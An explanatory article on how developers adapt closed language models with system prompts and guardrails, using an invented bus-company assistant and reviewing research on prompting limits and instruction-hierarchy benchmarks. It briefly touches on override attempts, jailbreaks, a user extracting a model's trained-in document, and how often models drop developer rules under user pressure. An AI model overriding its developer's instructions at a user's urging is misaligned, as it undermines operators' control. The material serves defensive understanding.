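# Adapting closed foundation models with base prompts and guardrails

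## What are base prompts and guardrails?

A base prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation between an AI model and its users. Most documentation calls it the system prompt. A guardrail is any measure that keeps the company's product within set limits. It can be a sentence in the base prompt or separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. With these tools, a company can turn a general model, which can write a sonnet or debug a program, into a product with one job.

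An invented bus company, Northmoor Buses, wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about fares, timetables and refunds. It pays for access to a model that another company, the provider, has trained. Whoever writes the instructions and checks, either Northmoor or a software firm working for it, is the developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the provider Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the developer the "operator". The passenger who types a question is the user.

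### The model and what a developer can change

A foundation model is a large model that its maker trains on broad data and that others can use for many tasks. The foundation models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce more of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed after training, so conversations with users do not change them.

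Text enters the model as tokens. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, defines a token as an atomic unit such as a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a single request can involve. OpenAI counts the input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes out before answering toward that limit. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide gives sizes from a little over 100,000 tokens up to one million, so a page of instructions takes up very little of the window. Northmoor's current fares are almost certainly not in the model's weights, so they have to be in the context window for the assistant to quote them correctly.

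A closed model is one that outsiders use through a service, without access to its weights. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run or retrain the model themselves. Northmoor's software sends a request to the provider's computers over an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. Through the API, the developer chooses the model and often its exact version. The developer also writes the instructions, adds example answers and documents, caps the length of the reply, and lists tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a timetable lookup. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers include earlier "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

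Developers can't change the model's weights unless the provider offers to retrain the model on their data as a paid service. They also can't change the rules that the provider has trained into the model. OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own messages into a request, and warns that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

### The bus company's base prompt

Northmoor's base prompt has seven lines.

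| Line | Text | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are the customer assistant of Northmoor Buses. | Sets the role |
| 2 | Answer questions about our fares, timetables and refunds. Politely decline anything else. | Limits the scope |
| 3 | Take every fare, time and refund term from the company documents in this request. If they do not hold the answer, say so. | Ties facts to a source |
| 4 | Be friendly and plain, and never joke about delays. | Sets the tone |
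| 5 | Answer in at most 80 words. Write times on the 24-hour clock. | Fixes the format |
| 6 | Never promise a refund that the refund policy does not allow. | Forbids a costly mistake |
| 7 | If a passenger reports an injury, wants to complain or asks for a person, give the staff number, 555 0100. | Hands over to staff |

This example is short but fairly typical. According to OpenAI, such a message generally contains, in order, the assistant's identity, instructions, examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and context such as private data. Line 1 gives the identity, and most of the other lines are instructions. The context is the company documents mentioned in line 3, which follow the seven lines in the request. Northmoor has written no examples, but it might add two or three if the answers kept coming out in the wrong format.

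The base prompt is in ordinary English, so it is easy to write but also easy to write badly. Suppose a passenger reports a fall on the stairs of a bus. The report isn't about fares, timetables or refunds, so under line 2 the model should politely refuse, but under line 7 it should give the staff number. A programmer would have had to spell out the exception, but here the model has to infer which line applies from what the two lines mean.

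### One request as the model receives it

A passenger types, "I bought a day ticket last week and never used it. Can I have my money back?" The model receives a much longer text. OpenAI (2025) has published the exact format of this text for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Here gpt-oss has to stand in for closed models, because their providers format the text on their own computers, where developers can't see it.

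Each message in that format opens with a marker and the name of a role. The text follows, and another marker closes the message. Software then joins the messages end to end, in this order:

| Layer | Who writes it | Contents in Northmoor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that trained the model | The model's name, the date at which its training knowledge stops, today's date, how much effort to spend on reasoning |
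| Developer | Northmoor | The seven lines, the definition of the timetable tool, the fare table and the refund policy, which allows refunds on unused tickets for 28 days |
| User | The passenger | The question about the day ticket |

An empty assistant message opens after the passenger's question, and the model generates text from that point. The model receives the whole request as a single sequence of tokens, with labels marking the roles. The layers can also overlap. In gpt-oss, the provider's layer identifies the model as ChatGPT, and OpenAI tells developers who want another identity to set it in their own layer. The model behind Northmoor's assistant would therefore receive two identities in a row and have to answer as the second.

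Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call this arrangement a prompt stack. They point out that an answer can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see what the others have written. The passenger does not see the seven lines, and Northmoor may not see everything in the provider's layer. OpenAI notes that, in applications built on the interface, the model also cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. Providers train their models to follow the higher layers when instructions conflict, and researchers have measured how well this works.

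A "system prompt" may be the provider's text in one document and the developer's in another. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* guide treats system text as the developer's and user text as the passenger's. OpenAI also used "system message" for the developer's instructions in its older models, but from o1 onward it asks developers to use a "developer" message, and its Model Spec reserves the system role for OpenAI. Northmoor's base prompt is the developer's layer under either naming.

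### Why the base prompt travels with every call

The model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* guide describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer sends the full conversation history each time. The developer sends the base prompt with it.

Northmoor's seven lines come to about 120 tokens. If each question takes roughly 30 tokens and each answer 70, leaving aside the company documents, the tenth request in a conversation contains the base prompt, nine earlier questions and answers, and the new question, for a total of 120 + 900 + 30 = 1,050 tokens. Over all ten requests, the model receives 6,000 tokens, of which the passenger typed 300. The base prompt accounts for 1,200 because Northmoor sends it with every request.

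Providers have reduced this burden in several ways. Anthropic is testing message threads, which store a conversation so that the developer sends only what is new, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI lets a developer link a request to the previous answer, but it still bills all the earlier input again, and Northmoor would have to resend any instructions it gave through the interface's dedicated instructions field. Caching saves more. The provider stores its processing of the start of a request and reuses it if the next request starts identically. In Anthropic's interface, the order is tools, then the base prompt, then the conversation, so changing one word of the base prompt means the provider must process the base prompt and everything after it again.

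Because the model is stateless, Northmoor's correction to line 6 can reach every passenger at their next question, with no retraining and no software to install. Statelessness also makes the base prompt easy to lose. If a bug drops the developer's layer from a request, the passenger is left talking to a general assistant that has no information about Northmoor.

A developer can also add an instruction partway through a conversation. If a strike stops all services at noon, Northmoor's software can append a message saying so to conversations already in progress. On the Claude models that support this, the message has the developer's authority from that point on, and the cache of the earlier text remains valid.

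### Guardrails outside the prompt

Usage of the word "guardrail" is loose. Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui (2026), in *From Intent to AI Pipelines*, apply it to structured instructions, to validation checks and to fixed steps that a conversation must go through. On that usage lines 2 and 6 of Northmoor's base prompt are guardrails already. An external guardrail is a check that separate software, or a separate model, runs on inputs, outputs or actions. Northmoor might have these:

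- An input filter stops abusive messages and obvious attempts to override the base prompt.
- A privacy filter deletes payment card numbers before the message leaves Northmoor's website.
- A topic classifier, a small model that sorts messages by subject, sends off-topic questions to a fixed reply.
- A fare check compares every price in a draft answer with the fare table.
- A promise check holds back any answer that offers a refund until software has confirmed that the ticket qualifies.
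- A payment rule in Northmoor's own code releases money only for unused tickets within the 28 days.
- A rate limit caps the number of messages that one passenger can send in an hour.

An example from the gpt-oss documentation shows the practical difference between the two kinds. A developer can describe in the prompt the exact structure an answer must have, such as a list with named fields. OpenAI cautions that this description influences the model but doesn't guarantee the structure. To guarantee it, the developer needs code that blocks any non-conforming token during generation.

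Refunds work similarly. Line 6 makes the model less likely to promise a refund wrongly, and the payment rule, if its code is correct, prevents any wrongful payment, whatever the passenger has talked the model into. But the payment rule doesn't stop the model from making the promise, so a passenger could still read that the money is on its way and be understandably angry when it doesn't arrive. Northmoor would therefore want the promise check as well, and would keep line 6 even with both checks in place.

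### What a base prompt is not

Despite the name, a base prompt has no special connection with a "base model". A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Base prompts today mostly go to the models that providers sell for applications, which have been trained further on conversations. In these conversations, as OpenAI describes it, the model plays a single participant, the assistant.

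Retrieval is closer to the base prompt, because it also adds text to the request. The application searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and pastes them in. Northmoor's base prompt stays the same for every passenger, while the retrieved passages change with each question. The application might add a timetable for a question about the last bus on Sunday, or the refund policy for one about a lost day ticket. Where the passages should go depends on how far the developer trusts them. OpenAI's guide lists context among the usual contents of a developer message, but Anthropic warns developers to keep retrieved documents and web pages out of system messages, since text there gains the developer's authority. Northmoor's own refund policy poses little danger, but a stranger's web page could contain instructions.

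Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. It typically requires a collection of example inputs with good outputs, and Ali and colleagues name the shortage of such data and the computing power required as its main limitations. A fine-tuned model behaves differently even when the request contains no instructions, whereas a base prompt affects only the requests that include it. Examples in a base prompt can look like training data, but the model picks up their pattern only for that request, without changing its weights.

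Providers also write long documents, such as *Claude's Constitution*, about how their models should behave, and readers easily mistake these for base prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce text that was not in its base prompt and seemed to come from training. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on the document, and later published the full constitution. At more than 35,000 tokens, it is over ten times as long as the base prompt Anthropic had published for the same model. Anthropic publishes base prompts, at least those for its own chat applications, where it is both provider and developer, on its *System Prompts* page.

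### Early history

The practice began with base models. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and showed that it could take on a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, the model would usually continue with the French translation. The input had no roles or layers, and the writer had to arrange the text so that the desired answer was its natural continuation.

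In December 2021 two groups used the same property to produce something like an assistant. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, preceded the user's words with a passage describing their model Gopher as a polite and knowledgeable conversation partner, and Gopher continued in that character. Anthropic's researchers wrote a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. This prompt took up much of the context window of the time, so the team also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, which moved the prompt's effect into the weights.

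Providers then began to sell models already trained for conversation, so a developer could describe in a line or two the kind of behaviour that prompts in 2021 had needed whole conversations to demonstrate. In March 2023 OpenAI gave developers access to the model behind ChatGPT through an interface that took a list of messages, each with the role system, user or assistant. Standing instructions could go in the system message. Anthropic added a separate system prompt for Claude in November of that year.

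## How can a prompt change what a model does?

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model gives that answer 36% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36).

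Given a question alone, a model produces an answer with probability p(answer | question). Putting a base prompt s before the question changes this to p(answer | s, question), while the model's weights stay the same. Northmoor's line 6, which forbids improper refund promises, therefore makes some answers less likely and others more likely. Unlike a line of code, it usually leaves a forbidden answer with some probability.

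### The prompt as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation of why a sentence about refunds has this effect. Different kinds of documents in a model's training text follow different patterns. A short biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. A model therefore predicts the next word better if its calculations pick up what kind of document the text is. The paper calls this hidden kind a concept. A prompt can reveal a concept too. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", although its training never aimed at learning from examples. Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from the input in-context learning.

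In symbols, with the sum running over all concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor, a concept's weight after the prompt, comes from Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the concept's weight before the prompt multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

Suppose that Northmoor's model has learned only two kinds of speaker. The policy-bound speaker keeps to written terms, and the general speaker mostly tries to please. The numbers are invented:

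| | Policy-bound | General |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the base prompt | 10% | 90% |
| Relative likelihood of the base prompt | 50 | 1 |
| Weight × likelihood | 5 | 0.9 |
| Weight after the base prompt | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Chance of promising an improper refund | 1% | 20% |

Without the base prompt, the chance of an improper promise is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.1%. With it, the chance is 0.847 × 1% + 0.153 × 20%, or about 3.9%. Most of the remaining chance comes from the general speaker, who still has some weight. A prompt with stronger evidence could remove that part, but it could not bring the total below the policy-bound speaker's 1%.

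The passenger's words are also evidence. If a passenger writes something that is ten times more likely in conversations with a general speaker, the weights change from 5:0.9 to 5:9, and the chance of an improper promise goes back up to 13.2%.

Unlike the toy, a real model contains no list of speakers, and its training text covers far more than two kinds. Providers also train their models to follow instructions, so line 6 does more than make the request resemble a bus company's paperwork. A prompt that forbids refunds and one that grants them to everybody might be equally typical of such paperwork, yet they should lead to opposite answers. The formula represents this difference in its first factor, p(answer | concept, prompt), which the toy holds constant.

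Xie and colleagues proved a version of the Bayesian account of in-context learning for artificial text, assuming that the model has learned the text's statistics perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. Under these assumptions, each added example multiplies the odds against the wrong concepts, as long as it provides more information than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It stayed flat when the training data covered only one concept, and in-context learning failed on concepts that were not in the training data.

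Some of the behaviour fits the Bayesian account less well. In the same experiments, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, such a learner's forecast should not drift in a predictable direction as it takes in data drawn from that same forecast. The Bayesian account is best treated as an approximation, and it explains how models learn from examples better than how they follow rules.

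### Tasks that a prompt cannot reach

A prompt of a given length may not adapt even a perfect Bayesian predictor exactly to a target task. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random. They then looked for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the input, that would adapt the network to one coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After h heads in n flips, an ideal predictor puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Six flips with one head give 25%, and six with none give 12.5%, so no six-flip prefix gives exactly 20%. A long enough prefix could bring the prediction as close to 20% as desired.

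Genewein and colleagues tried to adapt a predictor to a mix of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%. No prefix they tried was optimal, but some methods that changed the model's weights were. Coin flips in a prefix push the predictor toward a single bias, so no sequence of flips can narrow it to exactly those two. A language model can at least take the sentence "the coin is one of these two" as input, so this limit may matter less for base prompts. Novel tasks are a more general problem, because under Bayes' rule, a concept that starts with zero probability stays at zero however strong the evidence. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new to a frontier model, because its training distribution isn't explicitly known.

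Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reached a similar limit from the arithmetic inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention. At each token, an attention head assigns shares of attention to the tokens in its input and averages the vectors they supply, weighted by those shares. Say that one token in the passenger's question gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens. A one-token prompt now arrives and takes half the attention. The old shares shrink to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If a is the prompt's share, then:

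new output = a × (prompt's vector) + (1 − a) × (old output)

A prompt shifts an attention head's output in a fixed direction, but unlike retraining, it cannot change how the head divides attention within the question. This limit holds strictly only within a single layer. The shifted output changes what the next layer receives, so attention can change there, though Petrov and colleagues show that this change is more limited than what retraining allows.

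Researchers have tested how far a prompt can change what a model does by using prefix-tuning, which places optimised vectors before the input at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix of this kind, so if no prefix can make the model perform a task, no text prompt can either.

| Tasks in the small model's training | Target task | Accuracy with a tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort numbers upward | Sort downward | 0% |
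| Sort upward, sort downward, add one, add two | Any one of the four | 90–98%, from about 25% |
| The same four | Sort upward, then add one | 93% |
| The same four | Count how often each number occurs | 1% |

So the prefix selected and combined existing skills but did not supply a missing one. Northmoor only needs to select skills, since any current model can already read a fare table and write a polite refusal. The test models were tiny, though, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes markedly change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more, but that prefixes still perform badly. It concludes that some other weakness must explain the poor results.

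About four months later, the same three researchers proved a result that sounds like the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any precision, given the right prefix. In the construction, each prefix vector stores a sample point and the function's value there. The head averages the stored values, giving most weight to the points nearest the input, so the prefix is in effect a lookup table with smoothing between the entries.

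Both results can hold because they concern different models. The 2023 limit applies to a model with any weights, while the 2024 theorem is that suitable weights exist, which Petrov and colleagues constructed by hand. In their construction, the prefix stores the answers, so the head doesn't need a new pattern of attention over its input and the 2023 limit is not an obstacle. Petrov and colleagues consider such weights unlikely to arise from training on real data. The prefix may also have to be impractically long. For a sphere of dimension 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the prefix length required by their proof by roughly 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. A better proof might require a far shorter prefix.

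Other existence proofs have followed. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that a one-layer attention network with random weights, rather than specially built ones, can approximate a broad class of functions. Their prompts are "soft": vectors of arbitrary numbers that need not correspond to any words. Northmoor cannot use such prompts because it can send its closed model only text.

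Text prompts are much more restrictive. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but only 3 one-token prompts, so these prompts can produce at most 3 of the 27. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of manageable length. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also prove that, with high probability, prompts much shorter than the task add little, and much longer ones lead to the same answer for all questions of equal length with the same last token. Commercial base prompts of several thousand tokens don't have that last effect, so the theorem probably doesn't set a practical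 limit on prompt length.

### Seventeen models from the inside

These theorems concern what a prompt could do in principle. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured what base prompts did inside 17 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They wrote 20 base prompts, four in each of five categories, and ran each with the same 100 general questions. For comparison, they also ran the questions without a base prompt.

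At each layer they recorded the activations, the numbers that the layer computes for each token. Call the table of activations with the prompt X and the table without it Y, with a row for each token and a column for each number, and subtract from every column its average. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to rotation and uniform rescaling, and 0 if they have no linear relation. With a single column it is just the squared correlation. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the threshold about 16 standard deviations below the noise. (The paper gives about 300, which does not follow from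 those figures.)

| Category | What a typical prompt asks for | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Talk like a grumpy old man | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Be a constitutional lawyer | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The averages cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points for persona prompts. Persona prompts also changed many more layers than safety prompts in the larger models, 81.5% versus 9.1% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 33.0% versus 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer. A request to answer as a Shakespearean actor changed more layers than one to answer as a kindergarten teacher, so prompts probably change more layers when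 they ask for a style further from the model's usual one.

Northmoor's line 5, on length and clock times, is a format instruction, and line 6 is closest to the safety group. By this measure, the line that would cost Northmoor money if it failed is among those that change the model's internal state least.

Usama and Chang tested whether a prompt changes few layers because its content never reaches the others. At each layer of the 14 smaller models, they trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the prompt's category from the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. The probes were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing, so the information is present throughout. However, the task may have been easy. There were only 19 different prompts, and if the same ones appeared in the training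 and test data, the probes could have learned to recognise each prompt without learning anything general about safety or format.

The patching test checked for cause and effect. While a model answered coding questions under a prompt, the researchers overwrote the activations in its five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. They repeated this with the five least changed layers and measured the shift in the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, overwriting the most changed layers had the larger effect. In the three largest models, the shift was above 0.42 for those layers and below 0.03 for the least changed ones. Some gap is expected, because overwriting a layer with nearly identical numbers can't do much. The test used ten coding questions, so it supports a causal role for these layers in code output but doesn't cover safety instructions.

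### Small changes and strong effects

Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. They offer this as an explanation for jailbreaks (messages that get a model to break its rules), but they did not test any. They found that the average internal change was small, but a small change can still have a strong effect.

For one thing, the questions were harmless. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking is barely relevant when the model is explaining photosynthesis. A fairer test would measure the activations on requests that the instruction forbids.

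CKA also misses some kinds of change. It subtracts the column averages, which removes any shift that is identical for every token, however large. It barely detects small changes, because if a change in the activations is ten times smaller, the drop in CKA is roughly a hundred times smaller. A refusal may need only a small, uniform shift, which CKA could miss. Usama and Chang cite work by Arditi and colleagues that traced refusal to a single direction in the activations.

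The toy calculation treats "refund" and "no refund" as single tokens, so the model chooses between them based on the difference between their final scores. Lowering the chance of "refund" from 18.1% to 3.9% takes a change of about 1.7 in that difference, which doesn't require half the layers to change.

Some evidence points the other way. Across the 17 models, those with more changed layers also gave more varied answers under the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But this compares models with one another, not safety prompts with persona prompts, and it measures variety by overlap in wording. That measure could understate the effect of a safety rule, which might change only one answer in a hundred and still be fully effective, while a Shakespearean accent changes every sentence.

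One of the four "safety" prompts that Usama and Chang tested told the model that it had no restrictions. Its layer-by-layer profile matched that of the three restrictive prompts with a correlation of 0.997, which shows that both kinds of instruction disturbed the same layers in similar proportion. Usama and Chang interpret this as evidence that both use the same pathways, but the correlation doesn't measure direction, so two prompts could push the activations in opposite directions and still produce matching profiles.

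### From open models to closed ones

Tests like these require access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models do not give. The general points are the safest to apply to closed models. Any model that generates text from token probabilities conditions on its base prompt, and Petrov and colleagues' limit applies to any model that uses standard attention, though outsiders often can't confirm that a closed model does.

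The overall share of changed layers varied widely even among the open models, from 3.6% to 68.8%, and model size did not predict it well. In the Qwen family the share levelled off at about 20% beyond 14 billion weights, while in the LLaMA family it kept rising. Usama and Chang decline to extrapolate beyond 72 billion weights. Most of their models also date from 2024, and a provider that has since trained its models more heavily on system instructions may have changed how many layers those instructions affect. Northmoor can only compare outputs from the closed model it uses. It can send the same refund questions a few hundred times with line 6 and without it, and count the improper promises.

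## How reliably do models obey a base prompt?

Line 5 of Northmoor's base prompt limits answers to 80 words. If a passenger writes, "Explain your refund rules in at least 300 words", the model cannot satisfy both instructions. Providers have published rules for whose instruction takes precedence, and they train their models to follow these rules. How often the models comply depends heavily on the kind of conflict. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, followed its base prompt in 92% of cases in one test and 41% in another.

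### What the providers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, in an order it calls the chain of command:

| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nobody, including OpenAI's own system messages |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The base prompt, and some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults |
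| User | The user's messages, and some defaults | Developers; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | The remaining defaults, such as style | Developers and users, even by implication |

Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier answers have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date this order of authority to September 2025. The notes on the August 2026 update mention no change to it.

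To apply the order, the model should collect every instruction that might be relevant, then drop any that conflicts with a higher one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Northmoor's passenger should therefore get the refund rules in 80 words. The model should also consider the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer writes only that the assistant serves a recipe app and gives culinary advice. If a user asks for sports news, the assistant should politely steer the conversation back to cooking, even though the prompt never ruled out other subjects.

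Developers can change much of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. A hint is enough to change the tone, but changing a default such as objectivity takes an explicit instruction. Northmoor could tell its assistant to argue for the bus over the train, but could not authorise it to give passengers copyrighted novels, because a root rule protects creators' rights.

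Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow even an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Claude should trust Anthropic, operators and users in roughly that order, but the order isn't strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against those users. For example, Northmoor could confine Claude to the topic of buses, but Claude should still tell passengers when it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere. Northmoor also couldn't have Claude deny being an AI to a passenger who sincerely asks.

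### How a model learns precedence

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that people often compare precedence among instructions to privilege in computing. An operating system runs code that checks whether a program has permission to open a file, but a language model has no such check between its layers of instruction. The base prompt takes precedence over the passenger's messages only to the extent that training has made answers that respect this order more probable.

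In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to put higher-level instructions ahead of lower-level ones, which they called the instruction hierarchy. They split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and put the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the answer that the whole request would have received. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. They trained the model first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well.

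Wallace and colleagues released few details of their data. Mu and colleagues published theirs, and their procedure shows what such training involves:

1. They collected 1,850 base prompts that people had written for assistants on two public platforms, OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the guardrails in each prompt. It then wrote about five user messages that conflicted with them and five that didn't, 18,497 messages in all. The harmless messages were there to keep the trained model from refusing too much.
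3. GPT-4o answered the messages, and smaller models learned to reproduce its answers.
4. For about 10,000 of the messages, a weaker model wrote three answers and Claude picked the worst. The smaller models then learned to prefer GPT-4o's answer to that one.

The last step used direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(β × (g₁ − g₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

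Here g₁ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since the step began, g₂ is the same for the rejected answer, and β is a constant the researchers choose. Suppose a passenger asks Northmoor's assistant to recommend a hotel. If training doubles the probability of a polite refusal and halves that of a recommendation, g₁ − g₂ is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The model has to learn the rule "developers outrank users" by generalising from thousands of such pairs, rather than receiving it as a line of code.

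Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, passed 39% of the researchers' 239 hand-written test cases after ordinary training on conversations. Training on a mixture that included the realistic prompts raised this to 46%, and the preference step raised it to 65%, level with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the tests, so some of the gain may come from imitating the grader's habits, although its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134 answers.

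OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail when the situation changes.

Models can also process the layers in much the same way. In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) relabelled base prompts as user messages in open-weight models and found that the share of attention the models gave them barely changed. Attention is only an indirect measure of obedience, but the result fits the view that the label does little unless training gives it meaning. The published format for DeepSeek R1 has no label for the base prompt, which simply comes first. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that obeying base prompts was not a priority for the model's maker.

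### Ordinary base prompts

To build their test, Qin and colleagues selected 500 base prompts from the logs of real applications and rewrote each to contain several checkable rules. They paired each prompt with a conversation of five user messages. Of the 2,500 messages, 549 conflicted with the base prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers of 16 models against human-written checklists.

GPT-4o's score depends heavily on the measure. It kept 87% of the rules, but because an average of 2.4 rules applied to each message, it kept all of them in only 76% of its answers. About 32% of its conversations had no fault in any of the five answers. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well, while the weakest model, Qwen2-7B, kept every rule in 27% of its answers.

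Conflicting instructions made little difference to the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, which kept every rule in 76.6% of its answers without a conflict and 76.5% with one. Most of its failures therefore came from missing a rule, not from misjudging which instruction took precedence. Qwen2-72B fell from 67% to 53%, which suggests that it had learned to follow instructions better than it had learned whose instructions take priority.

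Mu and colleagues based their handwritten cases on 14 real base prompts, which they kept out of the training data. One prompt sets up an assistant that writes sales emails and must not engage with anything else. A user who can't cancel a television subscription asks it for a cold email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. GPT-4o explained that it could only help with sales emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, presumably because the request resembled its job. Over all the cases, Llama 3.1 8B passed 47%, GPT-4o 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, 83%. About half of the cases also contained a list of banned words, so the scores partly measure whether models avoided those words, as well as whether they stayed on topic.

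### Simple conflicts over format

The lowest scores come from conflicts that look trivial. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The base prompt contained one rule, and the user's message contained the task and the other rule. Swapping the two rules gave 1,200 cases in total, which software could score without a human or a model as judge. Another version added "You must always follow this constraint" to the base prompt.

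| Model | Follows a single rule, no conflict | Follows the base prompt's rule in a conflict | The same, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

Averaged over these and several other versions, including longer and more natural prompts, the range was 10% to 46%, with GPT-4o at 41%. The models could follow each rule when it was given alone. They rarely mentioned the conflict, so a developer who read only the answers would usually not learn of it. Geng and colleagues report that appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the system and user labels did. They suggest that models learn such social cues from their original training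 text, before any training on precedence.

Some of these failures may not be disobedience. A base prompt that contains only "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" could be stating a house style, which a sensible employee might drop for a customer who wants a short answer. If this ambiguity were the whole explanation, the added sentence should have removed most of the failures. It raised GPT-4o's score by 17 points on the simple prompts but only by 5 on the longer ones, so ambiguity probably explains some of the failures but leaves many unexplained. Mixed answers also counted against the models, since a reply in both English and French was scored as satisfying neither rule.

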